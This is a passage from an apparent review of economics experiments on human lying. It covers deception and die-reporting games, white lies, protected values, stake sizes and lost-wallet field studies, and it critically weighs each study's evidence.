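Battigalli and colleagues propose another explanation, which they call simple guilt. A person feels guilty when someone else gets less than the person thinks they expected, and the guilt grows with the shortfall. This would help to explain why people are reluctant to lie in some settings and untroubled by it in others. It also complicates the comparison with the dictator game, because a sender who recommends the worse option may raise the receiver's hopes and then disappoint them, whereas a dictator sends no message. Some of the 25 to 38 points in the bottom row of the table could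 then reflect another kind of concern for the receiver, a reluctance to disappoint them. Abeler and colleagues ruled out such a reluctance as an explanation for reporting games, but those games have no receiver.

Other feelings about the receiver can encourage lying. Cabrales and co-authors found that some senders appear to lie, even though they dislike lying, to stop the receiver from earning more than they do.

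### Telling the truth in order to deceive

A sender who thinks the receiver will do the opposite of what the message recommends can profit by telling the truth. In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2007) repeated Gneezy's three treatments in Jena with 285 pairs of players and the same amounts in euros. After sending the message, each sender said which option they expected the receiver to choose.

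| | Gain €1, other loses €1 | Gain €1, other loses €10 | Gain €10, other loses €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied | 44% | 35% | 59% |
| Told the truth, expecting the receiver to follow it | 31% | 36% | 9% |
| Told the truth, expecting the receiver to do the opposite | 25% | 28% | 32% |

In the last treatment 41% of senders told the truth, but only 9% expected their honesty to cost them ten euros. The other honest senders expected the receiver to distrust them and pick the option that paid the sender more. Receivers followed the message 72% of the time across the three treatments, so most of these senders were wrong, and many lost money without meaning to.

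These answers don't prove an intention to deceive. A sender might tell the truth on principle and also expect not to be believed. To check, Sutter had teams of two or three people play the game and videotaped the senders' discussions. Of the 68 sender teams, 37 told the truth while expecting the receivers to choose the other option. Of these, 34 said outright that the truth would earn them more because the receivers wouldn't believe it. Only three told the truth because they wanted to avoid lying.

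The tapes are convincing evidence of how the teams reasoned, but individuals may reason this way less often. Teams lied less than individuals and were much more likely to expect not to be believed, perhaps because talking a problem over encourages this kind of reasoning. Nobody taped the individual senders, and they gained nothing by answering the question accurately. Sutter acknowledges that some of them may have engaged in wishful thinking, especially with ten euros at stake.

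The problem is smaller in Gneezy's own experiment, where about 80% of senders expected the receiver to follow the message. If the other 20% all told the truth in order to deceive, and were spread evenly across the treatments, removing them would shrink the gaps between the deception game and the dictator game from 30, 25 and 38 points to about 10, 5 and 18. Even in this worst case, some lying aversion remains in each treatment, though the smallest gap could easily be due to chance.

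*Dishonesty under scrutiny* (van de Ven and Villeval, 2015) found no sign that a wish to look honest keeps senders truthful in the deception game. The experiment added an observer who gained from the sender's lies. Revealing the sender's identity to the observer made no difference to lying, and neither did letting the observer tell the receiver about a lie. Senders may not fear the disapproval of someone who profits from their lies, so the result doesn't rule out a concern about exposure in general.

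### Lies that help the other person

Experimenters can also remove the harm by making the lie help the other person. In *White lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) distinguish altruistic white lies, which help the other person at the liar's expense, from Pareto white lies, which help both. (Economists use "Pareto" for a change that benefits some people and hurts none.) Refusing to tell a Pareto white lie leaves both people worse off, so neither concern for the other person nor self-interest can explain the refusal, and it looks like a pure dislike of lying.

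In the main test, the sender learned that a die had come up 2 and sent the receiver a message naming a number. The receiver, who knew nothing about the payoffs, then picked a number from 1 to 6. Both players earned $20 if the receiver picked 2 and $30 otherwise. Even so, 35% of senders told the truth. The experimenters paid only one participant in twenty, so the extra $10 was worth 50 cents on average to each player, but there was no selfish or kind reason to turn it down.

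The exception, again, is a sender who expected disbelief. Let $p$ be the probability that the receiver picks the number in the message. A true message leads to the lower payoff with probability $p$. A false message leads to it only if the receiver happens to pick the true number from the other five, which has probability $(1-p)/5$. Telling the truth therefore pays better whenever $p$ is below one in six.

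Vanberg (2017), in *Who never tells a lie?*, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg and asked senders what they expected the receiver to do. Of 106 senders, 32 told the truth, close to the original share. But 24 of those 32 expected the receiver to pick a different number, and 19 of the 24 said they had chosen their message to earn as much as possible. The other eight expected the receiver to follow their message, though three of them said they had chosen at random. Vanberg estimates that between 6% and 16% of senders behaved as if they disliked lying in itself, depending on how he counts the doubtful cases.

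Because nobody had a financial reason to answer those questions truthfully, Vanberg also designed two experiments in which senders could expect to be believed. In one, 36 students played in fixed pairs, and both players knew they would always earn the same amount as each other. Senders expected the receiver to follow the message in 93% of the cases where a lie paid both players more. Vanberg found no evidence of a pure aversion to lying in either experiment.

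With so few pairs, he could have missed a small group of people who would tell the truth. Even if none of 18 independent senders did, such people could still make up as much as about 15% of the population. The instructions also called the two players a team, which may have made a false message feel like a move in a shared game.

Most researchers have reached a different conclusion. Cartwright, Xue and Brown (2021), in *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, list 13 studies, ten of which found people averse to lies that benefit both sides. Many of these used tasks where the other player couldn't react to a message, so a sender had no reason to tell the truth in the hope of being disbelieved. In their own experiment, one student guessed ten coin flips and another flipped the coin and marked the guesses. When each correct guess paid both students, the markers reported an average of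 5.77 correct guesses in Britain and 6.10 in China, where honest marking would give about 5. They took only 15% to 22% of the extra money that lying could have brought.

Fear of being caught could explain much of this restraint, because a marker who reports ten correct guesses out of ten is claiming a result that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The restraint may therefore not reflect as strong a reluctance to tell even a helpful lie as it appears to.

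### Pooled results by type of lie

*Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2018) pooled 8,728 decisions from 65 treatments by 14 research groups. Its main purpose was to compare men and women, but it also shows how honesty varies with who benefits from the lie.

| Effect of the lie | Decisions | Honest men | Honest women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the liar, harms the other person | 4,161 | 36% | 44% |
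| Helps both | 1,627 | 26% | 29% |
| Helps the other person, costs the liar | 2,940 | 76% | 83% |

More than a quarter of people told the truth even when the lie helped both players, which nobody should have done if concern for the other person were the only reason for honesty. Some may have told the truth expecting not to be believed, and others may have been careless or confused. Capraro's group, which ran eight of the nine treatments in that row, has also used a version of the game in which the second player makes no choice. Players in that version can't use the truth to mislead, but they can still misread the instructions. The treatments also differed in their payoffs, so the drop from about 40% honest in the first row to about 28% in the second is only a rough guide to how much the harm matters.

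In the last row, around a fifth of people gave up money to tell a lie that helped someone else. The honesty of the majority is weaker evidence that they dislike lying, because telling the truth also earned them more.

Women were more honest than men both when the lie harmed the other person and when it helped the other person at the liar's expense. For lies that helped both, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Concern for others could explain why women told fewer harmful lies, but by itself it should have led them to tell more altruistic ones. Erat and Gneezy had found that women did tell more altruistic lies, but in the pooled data they told fewer. A stronger dislike of lying among women would fit both results. So would a stronger preference for equality, since in all the altruistic treatments the truth left the two players with more equal payoffs.

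### Adding a victim to a reporting game

Researchers can also start from a reporting game and add a victim, someone who loses money if the player lies. Doing this in the Zurich die game had no clear effect. In Kajackaite and Gneezy's two-player mind game, adding a victim reduced winning claims from 47% to 29% when $5 was at stake, but made no significant difference at the other sums.

Gneezy and Kajackaite (2020), in *Externalities, stakes, and lying*, ran a larger test in Berlin with 600 participants who could lie. Each clicked one of ten boxes on a screen, saw a number from 1 to 10, and earned as many euros as the number they reported. The computer recorded the number they saw. In the version with a victim, another participant received €11 minus the reported number. The researchers also ran both versions with all payments multiplied by five.

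| | No victim | Victim | No victim, five times the money | Victim, five times the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number reported | 7.78 | 7.05 | 7.50 | 7.34 |
| Falsely reported a 10 | 30% | 14% | 22% | 17% |
| Exaggerated, but reported less than 10 | 11% | 22.5% | 18% | 21% |
| Reported less than they saw | 1% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

With the smaller payments, about as many people lied when there was a victim as when there wasn't (42% in one version and 41.5% in the other). But when there was a victim, fewer people claimed the full €10, more exaggerated by a smaller amount, and ten of the 200 gave up some of their own money for the other person by reporting too low a number. These people may have felt worse about a lie that hurt someone, or may have disliked leaving the victim with one euro while they took ten, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

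Assuming people saw an average of about 5.5, the standardized report was 0.51 without a victim and 0.34 with one. This means people gave up about half of what lying could have earned them when nobody else lost by it, and about two-thirds when somebody did. The amount they gave up without a victim was roughly three-quarters of the amount they gave up with one, so concern for the victim doesn't explain most of the sacrifice.

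With five times the money, none of the differences between the two versions was significant, and the researchers conclude that having a victim reduces lying only when the stakes are low. The data support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The high-stakes groups were half the size of the low-stakes groups, and the victim's effect on the reported number fell from 0.73 to 0.16, a change not much larger than chance could produce.

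### The price without a victim

Concern for the receiver accounts for a large part of the price people put on honesty in a deception game, and for most of it when a lie would gain the sender a little and cost the receiver a lot. It can't explain why people leave money unclaimed in ordinary reporting games, where their honesty benefits no other participant.

Yet Vanberg's results suggest that few people will refuse a lie that helps both sides when they expect the other person to believe it. A general dislike of false statements should apply to that lie as much as to a misreported die roll. But misreporting a die roll benefits only the liar, so it can look greedy or dishonest to others and to the liar, while a lie that also helps a partner is easy to excuse. When a lie hurts nobody, people seem to forgo money mostly to avoid being the only one who profits from it, and many may forgo very little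 to avoid the lie itself.

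## The view that some people will not lie at any price

Enough money could in principle outweigh every motive described so far, including a dislike of lying, a wish to look honest and a hatred of causing harm. But some people may follow Augustine and Kant's strict rule against lying. These people would have an infinite lying cost, so no amount of money would get them to lie.

Group averages can't show whether such people exist, because those who refuse the largest sum on offer may include both people who would lie for more money and people who wouldn't lie for any amount.

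The chief-executive experiment in Zurich also leaves open whether some people would refuse to lie at any price. Gibson and colleagues rejected the two-type model, but a population could still include some people who never lie and others who would lie for differing amounts of money.

### Following the same person across payments

To find people whose honesty doesn't change with the payment, researchers have to test the same person with several payments. *Does everyone have a price?* (Hilbig and Thielmann, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants rolled dice repeatedly for different payments, with more than €100 at stake. Earlier studies had mostly offered small sums and tested different people at each sum.

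The repetition is necessary because a single report reveals little. If people rolled a die ten times for the same prize, and only one of the six numbers won, an honest person would win five or more times in only about 1.5% of cases. Someone who lies on half of their losing rolls would claim at least five wins about 80% of the time, so ten rolls would expose most people who lie that often. Someone who lies on one losing roll in ten would claim five or more wins only about 8% of the time, and would usually pass as honest.

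Hilbig and Thielmann distinguish four groups. The last column of the table translates each group into the terms of the threshold rule.

| Group | As the payment rises | Price of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Brazen liars | Cheat for practically any payment | Close to zero |
| Corruptible individuals | Cheat more | Finite |
| Small sinners | Tend to cheat less | No single threshold |
| Honest individuals | Do not cheat, even for large payments | Above the largest payment, or none |

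An average can hide the differences between these groups. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 are honest individuals, 20 are brazen liars, 25 are corruptible and 25 are small sinners. For €1, the brazen liars and the small sinners lie. For €100, the small sinners stop lying and the corruptible individuals start, so the number of liars stays at 45 even though half the people have changed their behaviour. Hilbig and Thielmann conclude that comparisons between different people often obscure the effect of money, especially when the payments are too small to tempt anyone.

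Small sinners also make it harder to count the people who will not lie at any price. A small sinner might lie for €1 but refuse to lie for €100, perhaps for fear of exposure, and so would look incorruptible in an experiment that offered only €100.

The honest individuals are the most likely to refuse to lie for any amount of money, but a few of them may have lied too rarely for anyone to notice. Others might behave differently on another day, since the Zurich students who played the die game twice claimed more the second time. And a person who refuses to lie for a little over €100 might still lie for €200.

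### Declaring that honesty is beyond price

Researchers can also look for people who would not lie at any price by asking them whether honesty is a protected value, one they would not trade for any gain. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. "Do not lie" is such a rule, whereas a wish for fewer lies in the world concerns a consequence.

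*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes several signs that people hold a value as an absolute rule. They follow the rule even when breaking it would make no difference. Someone with a protected value for forests may refuse to buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would not affect the company. They also tend to think that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, and may refuse to destroy one forest to save several others. Someone who held honesty this way would refuse to tell a trivial lie as firmly as a serious one, and would not lie to prevent two other people from lying.

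Baron and Leshner measured protected values by asking people whether each action would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or would never be acceptable. The questionnaire in the chief-executive experiment measured how strongly each student protected truthfulness, not just whether they did.

Students with higher scores were more likely to tell the truth, so their declarations had some bearing on what they did. Gibson and colleagues also gave the students standard questionnaires that measure the tendency to give flattering answers about oneself, either to impress others or out of self-deception. Neither tendency predicted who would tell the truth, which makes it less likely that high scorers were just people who like to present themselves well.

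Yet money seemed to matter even to the students who protected truthfulness most. In the statistical model, the effect of money was roughly half as strong at the maximum score for protecting truthfulness as at the average score. The effect should have been zero for anyone who refused all trade-offs, although the model is a poor guide to the few students with the very highest scores.

Gibson and colleagues mention another reason why high scorers might tell the truth. Honesty may be a cheap way to express who they are, much as people vote even though one vote almost never decides an election. People who hold honesty as a protected value should still tell the truth when lying would earn them a large sum, while people who are expressing an identity should start lying once honesty becomes expensive. The sums in the experiment were too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

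### Pressing people for exceptions

People who say "never" may not have thought of a good enough reason to make an exception. To test this, Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes from a manufacturer that employs young children. On average, the students called 57% of the actions unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each of these actions, they thought of one about half the time, but they withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

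Two online experiments gave mixed results. In one, where people could choose from a wider range of answers, the share of protected values fell only from 57% to 54% after the challenge. In the other, some participants had to look for exceptions to half of the actions on their list. The share they protected fell from 48% to 34% among those actions and stayed almost the same among the rest.

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are unstable and open to challenge. Their results support a weaker claim. People seem to overstate some of their absolute refusals, but most of the refusals remained after people were asked to think harder.

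The exceptions people imagined also rarely involved giving up a value for money. In the experiment where the share fell to 34%, most exceptions to protected values involved giving up some of a thing to save more of it, such as letting one species die out to save others. Earlier questions about such trades may have prompted these answers. But in a separate survey of 50 people, economic benefits justified an action in only 11% of cases, compared with 30% for saving a human life.

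These questions were about topics such as forests, dolphins and child labour, but the same distinction applies to honesty. Someone who says they would never lie may admit, when pressed, that they would lie to a murderer to protect a friend. They have abandoned the absolute rule, but there may still be no sum of money for which they would misreport a die roll.

Baron and Leshner also say that people surely break rules they endorse, and may then regret what they did instead of changing their values. A person who lies for €1,000 and regrets it has shown that their price is finite, even if they sincerely believed that nobody should lie for money. A questionnaire about protected values therefore can't replace a record of what people do.

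### Refusing every offer to look good

People's choices can also mislead, because someone with a finite price may refuse every sum offered in an experiment. In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) explain how this can happen and test their explanation with 697 people at a laboratory in Bonn. Participants could either take money for themselves or have the researchers donate €350 to treat tuberculosis patients in India. The researchers calculated that each donation would save one life on average.

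Some participants received a single offer of €100. Others filled in a price list, choosing between the money and the donation at each of 21 sums from zero to €200. The computer would draw one of the sums at random, and only the choice at that sum would count.

The list makes it cheap to appear incorruptible. Someone who privately values the donation at €120 loses €80 by turning down a single offer of €200. If they instead turn down every sum on the list, they lose out only when the sum drawn is above €120, and their average loss is about €17. If looking good is worth €20 to this person, they will refuse the whole list but accept a single offer of €200.

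Bénabou and colleagues call such people "observationally deontological", meaning that their choices look like those of someone following an absolute moral rule. Their model allows for people who really have an infinite price, but it can produce the same behaviour without them.

The experiment also varied who would learn about the choices. In the private version, not even the experimenters could connect a choice with a name. In the observed version, participants knew they would have to read their decision aloud to a three-person committee that would rate it. The table shows the share who chose the donation over €100.

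| | Single offer | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 59% | 48% |
| Observed | 63% | 72% |

An audience had little effect on people with a single offer, but it raised donations by 24 percentage points among those with a list. In private, fewer people chose the donation when they had a list. According to the model, this is because someone with a single offer can look as good as a truly devoted donor just by refusing it. Someone with a list would have to turn down much larger sums to look as good, and may decide that it isn't worth it.

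The gap between the two methods fell just short of statistical significance both in private and under observation. There is stronger evidence that being observed matters more with a list. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a university shop voucher, a choice with no moral significance, the two methods gave similar results.

In the private price-list group, 72% of people switched from the donation to the money at some point, so at most 28% refused every sum up to €200. Some of those who refused may have been trying to look good to themselves.

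The same problem could arise in any lying experiment that asks for several choices and carries out only one, although donating money is different from telling the truth. In the Munich sender game, people stated what they would say about each of six numbers, only one of which would be the real one. Some of the five who never lied may have been willing to lie for enough money, but chose to look incorruptible because each honest answer would reduce their pay only if its number turned out to be the real one.

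### A show of hands

Kajackaite and Gneezy report that they once asked a seminar audience of more than 100 people what type of person they were. All but one said they had a finite lying cost and would lie if the benefit outweighed it.

The poll was informal, and people may have answered in a way they thought would make a good impression. Among people used to weighing costs against benefits, claiming to be incorruptible could seem naive or even dishonest. The description also referred to benefits in general, so someone who would lie only to save a life belonged with the majority. The poll suggests that few people in such an audience hold an absolute rule against lying, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would refuse to lie for any amount of money.

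Kajackaite and Gneezy are more cautious about their own experiments. In the mind game, many people still told the truth when they could have gained $50 by lying. The sum may have been too small, these people may have had a very strong aversion to lying, some other concern may have held them back, or they may have been unwilling to lie for money. The researchers leave open what would happen at $500.

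### Could an experiment find an infinite price?

No series of offers can prove that a person has no price. Someone who refuses €100, then €10,000, then €1 million might still accept €2 million. But a single lie told for money shows that a person has one. Experiments can therefore set only an upper limit on the share of people who would not lie at any price.

If 20% of participants refuse the largest sum offered, the data will look the same whether those people would refuse any amount or would lie for millions. Fitting a curve to the results doesn't solve this problem, because the estimate of how many people would never lie then depends on the shape the researcher assumes for the curve beyond that sum.

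Researchers could still test this view with larger sums by offering the same people €100, €1,000 and €10,000 in a game where nobody could expose a lie. If hardly anyone who was honest at €1,000 lied for €10,000, few people would have prices between those amounts, and it would be more plausible that the rest would not lie at any price. With 100 participants, the €10,000 offers alone could cost €1 million.

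A lottery would cost the researchers less. Each participant could decide in advance whether to make a false report for €1 million, knowing that the decision would count with a probability of one in 10,000. The offer would cost at most €100 per person on average, but participants would also give up little by refusing it. Someone with a true price of €10,000 would lose only about €99 on average, so a modest wish to look or feel honest could be enough to hide that price. The price list has the same problem in a less extreme form.

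Researchers could also keep the money fixed and vary the lie. A person with an absolute rule should refuse to tell even a trivial lie, whereas someone who would lie for a large enough sum might agree as the lie becomes smaller. Baron and Leshner found that people were less likely to call a value protected when the harm was smaller or less probable, which suggests that some values people declare absolute are large but finite. Refusing a trivial lie would not prove that a person has an absolute rule, however, because someone who requires €1 million for any lie, large or small, would also refuse a smaller offer.

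An experiment can show at most that a person has no price below the largest sum it offered. That is enough for many practical purposes. An employer whose staff could gain at most €10,000 by lying doesn't need to know whether an honest employee would lie for €1 million.

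## Whether larger sums buy more lies

If many people would lie for enough money, larger rewards should lead more of them to lie. Researchers have tested this by running the same game with different sums. Lying rises with the reward in deception games, hardly changes in most reporting games, and falls in a few experiments with large payments.

### What each view predicts

If people only weigh the money against a fixed dislike of lying, a larger reward can raise the share who lie but can't lower it. The share stays the same if nobody's minimum price for lying is between the two sums. This view is therefore compatible with a share that stays level from $1 to $20, but not with one that falls.

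Lying can fall only if something that deters people grows along with the money. Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, work out when this happens. Suppose that telling the truth pays $m$, lying pays $n$, and the experimenter multiplies both by the same factor. The gain from lying grows in proportion to $n - m$. Suppose also that each euro of dishonest pay feels as bad as losing $v$ euros, on top of any fixed lying cost. This extra cost grows in proportion to $n$, so raising the payments makes lying more attractive only if

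$$v < \frac{n - m}{n}$$

For someone who saw a 3 and could claim a 6, the right-hand side is one half. Higher pay makes this person more likely to lie if $v$ is 0.4 and less likely if it is 0.6. If $v$ grows with the payments, lying can first become more common and then less common as pay rises.

The wish to look honest could deter lying more strongly as the sum grows, but models of it differ. In Abeler and colleagues' model, people dislike suspicion equally whatever the report pays, so they should be more willing to accept it for $50 than for $1. In Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model, the dislike grows in proportion to the gain, so people may behave the same way at any stake.

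Kajackaite and Gneezy assume that the fear of exposure grows faster than the money gained by lying. For example, a person might have a lying cost of $2 and a fear of exposure equivalent to a further cost of three cents times the square of the gain in dollars.

| Gain from lying | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying cost | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Cost of fear | $0.03 | $0.75 | $12 | $75 |
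| Gain minus both costs | −$1.03 | $2.25 | $6 | −$27 |

A hypothetical person lies for $5 and for $20, but not for $1 or $50. She would lie for any sum above $2 if nobody could expose her, so she refuses to lie for $50 because she could be exposed.

Reluctance to cause harm matters only when the lie has a victim. If the victim's loss grows in step with the liar's gain, larger sums should still bring more lies, as long as the liar cares less about the victim's dollar than about their own. If only the victim's loss grows, lying should fall. People who would not lie at any price limit how far the rate of lying can rise.

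### What the pooled experiments show

Abeler and colleagues pooled experiments that offered between a few cents and $50 for lying. Each extra dollar was associated with a standardized report 0.005 lower when they compared different studies, and 0.003 higher when they compared treatments within the same study. They conclude that larger rewards change behavior very little, and that raising them further is unlikely to make everyone claim the maximum.

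The within-study figure is the better guide because the treatments it compares usually share a laboratory and instructions. Although a slope of 0.003 per dollar is small, it would raise the standardized report by about 0.15 between $1 and $50, which is a large change when the average is 0.234.

A straight line may also fit the data badly. Most of the experiments offered only a few dollars, so the few with large payments strongly influence the slope. The $50 payments came from Kajackaite and Gneezy, who point out that the meta-analysis's finding about incentives relied heavily on their results. The meta-analysis is therefore not independent evidence about large sums.

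Gerlach and colleagues analyzed each task separately. In deception games, each extra dollar the sender could gain was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in false messages. In coin flips, an extra dollar was associated with an increase of 0.46 points in the standardized report. They found no such link in die-roll games or the matrix task.

These comparisons mix the effect of money with other differences between experiments. To isolate the effect of money, Gerlach and colleagues analyzed 33 studies that randomly assigned people to higher or lower pay and kept everything else the same. Higher pay increased lying in deception games but had no detectable effect in the other three tasks, including coin flips.

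Even in deception games, the size of the increase in reward did not predict how much lying rose, whether the researchers measured the increase in dollars or as a multiple. This is odd because, if larger rewards work by exceeding more people's prices, multiplying the reward by ten should usually produce more new lies than doubling it. The researchers infer that something other than the size of the reward must be responsible for the rise. The 33 studies, spread over four tasks, may also have been too few to reveal the relationship.

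The deception games also have a victim, and each extra dollar the receiver stood to lose was associated with about one percentage point fewer false messages. This is roughly the size of the effect of the sender's gain, so raising both amounts together might hardly change lying, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish that. In Gneezy's original game, lying rose when both amounts went from one dollar to ten. Given Hurkens and Kartik's reanalysis, however, such a rise is only weak evidence that larger sums overcome a dislike of lying itself.

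*Collaborative Dishonesty*, which covers 21 kinds of task and 10,923 participants, reports that larger rewards also went with more lying when people could cheat together. A lie that also pays a partner is easier to excuse, and may become easier still as the partner earns more. But in an experiment by Weisel and Shalvi (2015), where two players earned money only if they reported the same number, doubling the payments made no difference to how much they lied.

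### The same four sums in two games

The most informative experiment on stakes is Kajackaite and Gneezy's comparison of the die game with the mind game. For each sum, the table gives the winning claims and the share of losing players who lied.

| | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die game: claimed to win | 25% | 29% | 33% | 23% |
| Die game: share of liars | 10% | 15% | 20% | 8% |
| Mind game: claimed to win | 32% | 47% | 41% | 49% |
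| Mind game: share of liars | 18% | 36% | 29% | 39% |

With 75 people in each group, every estimated share of liars has a 95% margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points. In the mind game, the share rose by about 20 points between $1 and $50, but the true rise could be anywhere from 2 to 39. In the die game, the share fell by about 2 points, but the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 19 to a rise of 14. Money may therefore still affect lying in the die game, but by too little for this experiment to detect.

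Kajackaite and Gneezy's argument depends on money affecting lying differently in the two games. A significant rise in one game and a non-significant change in the other don't establish this. The two changes differ by about 23 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 48, so the data from these eight groups alone are not quite enough to show that the games differ.

The researchers also ran a variant of each game, again with 75 people at each sum. Before the die game, some participants spent 15 minutes copying questionnaire answers into a spreadsheet, knowing they would earn nothing for it. The researchers expected them to feel unfairly treated and use this as an excuse to cheat. The share who claimed a win was 32% at $1, $5 and $20, and 29% at $50, not significantly more than in the ordinary die game. In the two-player mind game, where a win left the partner with nothing, the share was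 28% at $1, 29% at $5, and 49% at both $20 and $50.

The next table shows the share of liars for each game and its variant combined, as in part of Kajackaite and Gneezy's analysis.

| | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both die games | 14% | 17% | 19% | 11% |
| Both mind games | 16% | 26% | 34% | 39% |

Combining the two versions of each game doubles the number of people and makes the contrast clearer. When the sum rose from $1 to $50, the share of liars grew by about 26 percentage points more in the mind games than in the die games (interval roughly 9 to 44). This is reasonably good evidence that money matters more when nobody can expose a lie. The combination is imperfect because the two-player version adds a victim, and at $5 the two mind games gave significantly different results.

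Under the threshold rule, the bottom row also shows how prices are spread. About 16% of people would lie for $1. Another 10% have prices between $1 and $5, 8% between $5 and $20, and 5% between $20 and $50. The remaining 61% have a price above $50 or would not lie for any amount.

Each doubling of the reward adds about four percentage points to the share of people who lie. Going from $1 to $5 produces about twice as many new liars as going from $20 to $50. An average effect per dollar hides this pattern and makes the two papers seem further apart than they are. The rise in the mind games is about 0.005 of the standardized report per dollar, not far from the 0.003 that Abeler and colleagues call a very small effect.

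### Does the fear of exposure explain the difference?

Kajackaite and Gneezy think that larger sums tempt people equally in both games, but in the die game also make them more afraid of being found out. An offer of $50 for writing down a 5 is strange enough to make a student who is used to earning $5 in experiments wonder whether someone is checking, and a lie for that much may start to seem like a crime.

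People lied more overall in the mind games, which supports this explanation. They were about 15 percentage points more likely to claim a win in a mind game than in a die game, after adjustment for the sum and the player's sex.

The evidence that fear grows faster than the money is weaker, because in the ordinary die game it comes almost entirely from the $50 group. The share of liars rose by about ten points between $1 and $20, similar to the rise in the mind game. It then fell from 20% to 8% at $50, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. In the version with the tedious task, the share barely changed.

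The results for men and women don't help much either. Men were about 10 percentage points more likely than women to claim a win in the die games and about 6 points more likely in the mind games, where the difference was not significant. Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest, after the fact, that the risk of exposure deterred women more than men. But the two gaps are too close to show that the difference between men and women changed between the games.

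Self-deception is a serious alternative explanation for the extra claims at $50, although Kajackaite and Gneezy doubt that it could increase with the payment. Someone unsure which number she thought of has more reason to remember it favorably for $50 than for $1, so some of those claims may have come from people who persuaded themselves that they had won. Asking participants to write their number down first would prevent this, but the record could expose anyone who lied.

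Evidence also suggests that removing the risk of exposure isn't enough to make people lie. Sealed envelopes hardly changed the reports in the Zurich die game, and the Germans who reported coin tosses by telephone hardly cheated. Kajackaite and Gneezy single out the telephone result as one that researchers still need to explain.

Lying rises with the reward in deception games, and it rose steeply in the chief-executive experiment, even though the experimenters could see every lie. The rules in both cases permitted lying, so people may fear being caught breaking a rule more than being seen to say something false. A die game that openly allowed players to report any number could test this explanation. If the explanation is right, larger sums should lead to more lies in that game, even without the privacy of the mind game.

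Based on their results, Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that it may be better to attach a large sum to the decision to cheat where people worry about being exposed, and a small sum where they don't. The advice to use small sums has some support, but the advice to use large ones relies on a fall in lying at $50 that might not replicate.

### Experiments in which lying fell

If larger sums make people more afraid of exposure, the effect should be strongest when the experimenter can see every lie. Le Maux and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 560 people in Rennes. In each of 20 rounds, participants clicked on boxes that hid the numbers from 1 to 6, then reported the number in the first box they had opened. The computer recorded the true number. Reports of 1 to 6 earned 10 to 60 cents in one group, €1 to €6 in another, and €4 to €24 in a third.

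Some participants also learned after each round how many of the others in their group had reported correctly. The table's first row gives results only for participants who didn't learn this, and the other rows give results for everyone.

| | 10–60 cents | €1–€6 | €4–€24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share who lied in a round | 32.5% | 31.6% | 20% |
| People who never lied | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| People who lied whenever they could gain | 12.5% | 12% | 5% |

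Multiplying the payments by ten had almost no effect on lying, but multiplying them by forty cut it by more than a third. The drop was about as large among people who learned what others had done. It also remains statistically significant after accounting for each person making 20 decisions and for group members influencing one another.

A fixed aversion to lying can't explain this fall, so a lie for €24 must have felt worse than a lie for €6. Le Maux and colleagues mention four possible explanations: an aversion to lying that grows with the payoff, a stronger concern for reputation, reluctance to take so much money from the experimenter, and gratitude for a generous offer. They say their data can't separate these. Participants said afterwards that they hadn't worried about punishment, so if they feared exposure, they feared embarrassment rather than a penalty.

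On average, each lie was worth less than the amount shown on the screen. Participants earned an average of €19.94 over the whole session. The experimenters can't have paid for all 20 rounds, because even the lowest payment in the top group would then have brought each of its members €80. This makes it harder to believe that participants had a general fear of taking too much money, though they may have reacted to the amount on the screen itself.

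The Berlin experiment with recorded numbers offers weak evidence of the same pattern. In the version without a victim, fewer people falsely claimed the maximum when the payments were five times as large.

In *The Wages of Dishonesty*, Balasubramanian, Bennett and Pierce (2017) had online workers in India flip six coins and paid them a bonus for every head they reported. Cheating increased as the bonus rose from 50 cents to $3 per head, then declined at the highest bonuses, which went up to $5. At $5, a worker could claim $30, more than these workers usually earned in a day. Reporting six heads out of six looks suspicious at any bonus, so the implausibility of the claim alone doesn't explain why cheating rose and then fell.

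Rahwan and colleagues found no such fall. In *High stakes* (2018), they report that even a 500-fold increase in the reward had little effect on cheating in a large online sample. But people who resisted cheating when the stakes were high later gave a smaller fraction of their earnings to charity. The researchers' explanation is that turning down a large sum made people feel they had already done something good. If that is right, people notice how much money honesty costs them, even though a higher cost leads few of them to cheat.

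### Lost wallets

The best-known result in which more money brought more honesty comes from outside the laboratory. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, theatres and other public places in 40 countries. The assistant told an employee that they had found the wallet on the street, then left. The wallets were transparent and contained business cards with an email address, so the employee could contact the owner.

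Employees tried to return about 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those with about $13. In three countries, some wallets held about $94. The rates there were 46% with no money, 61% with $13 and 72% with $94.

Keeping a wallet differs from telling a lie. Returning one also takes effort, and an employee who doesn't bother to email the owner of an empty wallet gains no money by it. People may therefore return full wallets more often than empty ones partly because they make more effort when the owner has more to lose. This concern for the owner can also outweigh the temptation to keep the money, especially for someone who would feel bad about causing the loss.

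Cohn and colleagues attribute the result to concern for the wallet's owner, combined with a reluctance to see oneself as a thief that grows with the sum. In a die game, by contrast, only the experimenter loses, and a person who misreports a roll for $5 may not think of it as theft. The wallet results therefore show that reluctance to act dishonestly can grow faster than the reward, at least up to $94 and when the victim is a particular person, but not that larger rewards reduce lying in general.

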